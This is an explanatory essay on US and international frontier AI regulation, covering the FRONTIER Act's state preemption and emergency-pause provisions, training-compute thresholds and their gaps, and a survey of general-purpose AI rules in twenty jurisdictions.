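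The administration has opposed narrow state laws as well as broad ones. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53 and required the largest developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

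In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but kept generally applicable laws and state rules on how people use AI, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan's office acknowledged that the override would reach a California law that has little to do with catastrophes and requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the floor on state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling".

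Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and narrowed the override. On July 23 they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which deals only with frontier models. Section 9(b) forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Under the savings clauses in Section 9(c), states may still enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI that state governments buy.

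The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the override's targets. Colorado's requirement to tell people about automated decisions would survive because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. This division is more defensible than the moratorium's because Congress would override state rules only on subjects for which it sets its own. Trahan's office says the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

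The bill's wording still has problems. Its duties apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds a model of any size. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold, the federal duties would not apply, and section 9 might override a state law meant to fill the gap. A state could argue that section 9 doesn't apply to smaller models because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, but courts would have to decide. The override also has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft, and nothing in section 9 would lift it if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace the state ones.

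The bill copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk but adds help with cyber weapons, which closes part of the gap on hacking. It also counts any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. But where SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". Help from a rival's free model is publicly available, so a developer could argue that its own equally dangerous model adds no catastrophic risk. The bill's separate exclusion for public information uses California's wording, which rules out this argument, so Congress could fix the problem by using that wording in both places.

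### An emergency stop for one model

The FRONTIER Act also allows pauses in AI development, though far narrower ones than the pause requested in the 2023 letter. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary may suspend its development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Each order must state the source of the risk and what would end the suspension.

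These conditions answer two of Scott Aaronson's questions about the letter: why a pause should last a particular time, and what would show that it was safe to resume. The bill doesn't explain its numbers of days, but an order would end early once its stated conditions were met. An order would also be a targeted measure, because it would bind one company over a stated danger.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This makes the trigger looser than it sounds, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. But the power is also unusually strict, since no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on this ground by any other means.

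### A floor for the states

Trahan has since proposed changing the override to "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She published a summary of the revised bill on November 19, 2026. By November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report.

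A federal floor would answer Carson's complaint, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state law could be stricter about which models it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of the federal 10²⁶, but more lenient about reporting, giving developers 30 days to report an incident instead of 15.

Technology companies object that a floor would leave them with different rules in every state. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument about AI laws in general, but it is weak for frontier models because the bill's main duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years, and such a company can afford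 to file several reports. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, proposed a different division of responsibility, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handling deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one action between its introduction and September 9, a referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress, where Trahan's version has better prospects.

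### What a count of operations catches

The AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use the amount of computation in training as a sign of danger. For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

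| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Legislators care about capability, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Before it starts training, a company can calculate how much computation it will use, and it would struggle to hide a run of this size. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold and about 289 days to reach the American one. More computation has also usually produced more capable models. "Training Compute Thresholds" (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, therefore argues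 that computation is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination, but that it should not determine by itself which precautions a developer has to take.

The filter misses some capable models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. By the estimate in the table, training V3 took a third of the computation that the EU set as its threshold, and the further training for R1 added relatively little. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's abilities, but the computation used to train the large one doesn't obviously count towards the small model's total. Choosing the best of a dozen replies, the method that made a small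 model as persuasive as a much larger one, happens after training and doesn't count.

Models for biology show the problem most clearly, because a specialised model can be useful for designing viruses after far less training than a chatbot needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Most specialised biological models are too small to be covered by SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which also exclude them for being too narrow to count as general-purpose.

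Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 1047 would have required safeguards and made developers liable for some harms, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. An inaccurate threshold therefore does less damage under SB 53.

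Thresholds also become outdated. A 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations today would require an eighth as many in two years, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵. A new model with the same dangerous ability would fall well below the American threshold.

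The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. This makes sense if the purpose is to cover only the newest models, whose abilities nobody has yet tested, because a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper. But if the purpose is to control a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, officials need to be able to lower the threshold. The EU's law handles this better, because the Commission can change the threshold in either direction and can extend the rules to a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable.

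The bill adds financial tests that have even less to do with danger. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework only if they have revenue above $50 million over three years and also meet the $1 billion spending threshold. A co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praises this targeted approach for sparing start-ups. But a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its strongest model only for its own research would also be exempt, and AI could speed up its own development there with the fewest outsiders watching.

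### How researchers decide what counts as specific

Few other governments have written rules this specific. In the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies in the EU and 19 other places. None of these places had a developer that had trained a model above California's threshold. The researchers had to separate rules about general-purpose AI from rules about AI in general and from older rules that happen to cover it.

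Under the first part of its test, a document counts as defining general-purpose AI only if it identifies a class of such models, or a recognised type such as generative AI, as what it governs. A law that mentions chatbots as one example of AI doesn't count. The second part covers duties to assess large-scale risks, meaning those that could plausibly lead to a major incident or disrupt a whole sector of the economy.

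Schwab and colleagues add two conditions for risks that come from the structure of a market, such as dependence on a few suppliers. The provision must direct somebody to assess the risk, and the risk must be "GPAI-driven", meaning that it arises from general-purpose AI and not from market structure in general. If most of a country's banks rented computers from one company, a power cut there would stop payments whatever software the banks used, so that risk is generic. If the banks all used the same model to approve loans, and it suddenly began rejecting creditworthy borrowers at every bank, the risk would be GPAI-driven. The same distinction could make the complaint about unelected tech leaders more precise.

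Only 22% of the provisions in the survey were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding documents did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The definition test depends on a law's wording, so these figures don't measure how well people are protected. A technology-neutral law against fraud would not define general-purpose AI, but it would still punish someone who commits fraud with a chatbot.

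Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered the capabilities of AI systems. For many harms this is the right emphasis, because most of what a general-purpose model can do is useful. But officials can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has tried it. Although that is soon enough for a misleading advertisement, it may be too late for a virus.
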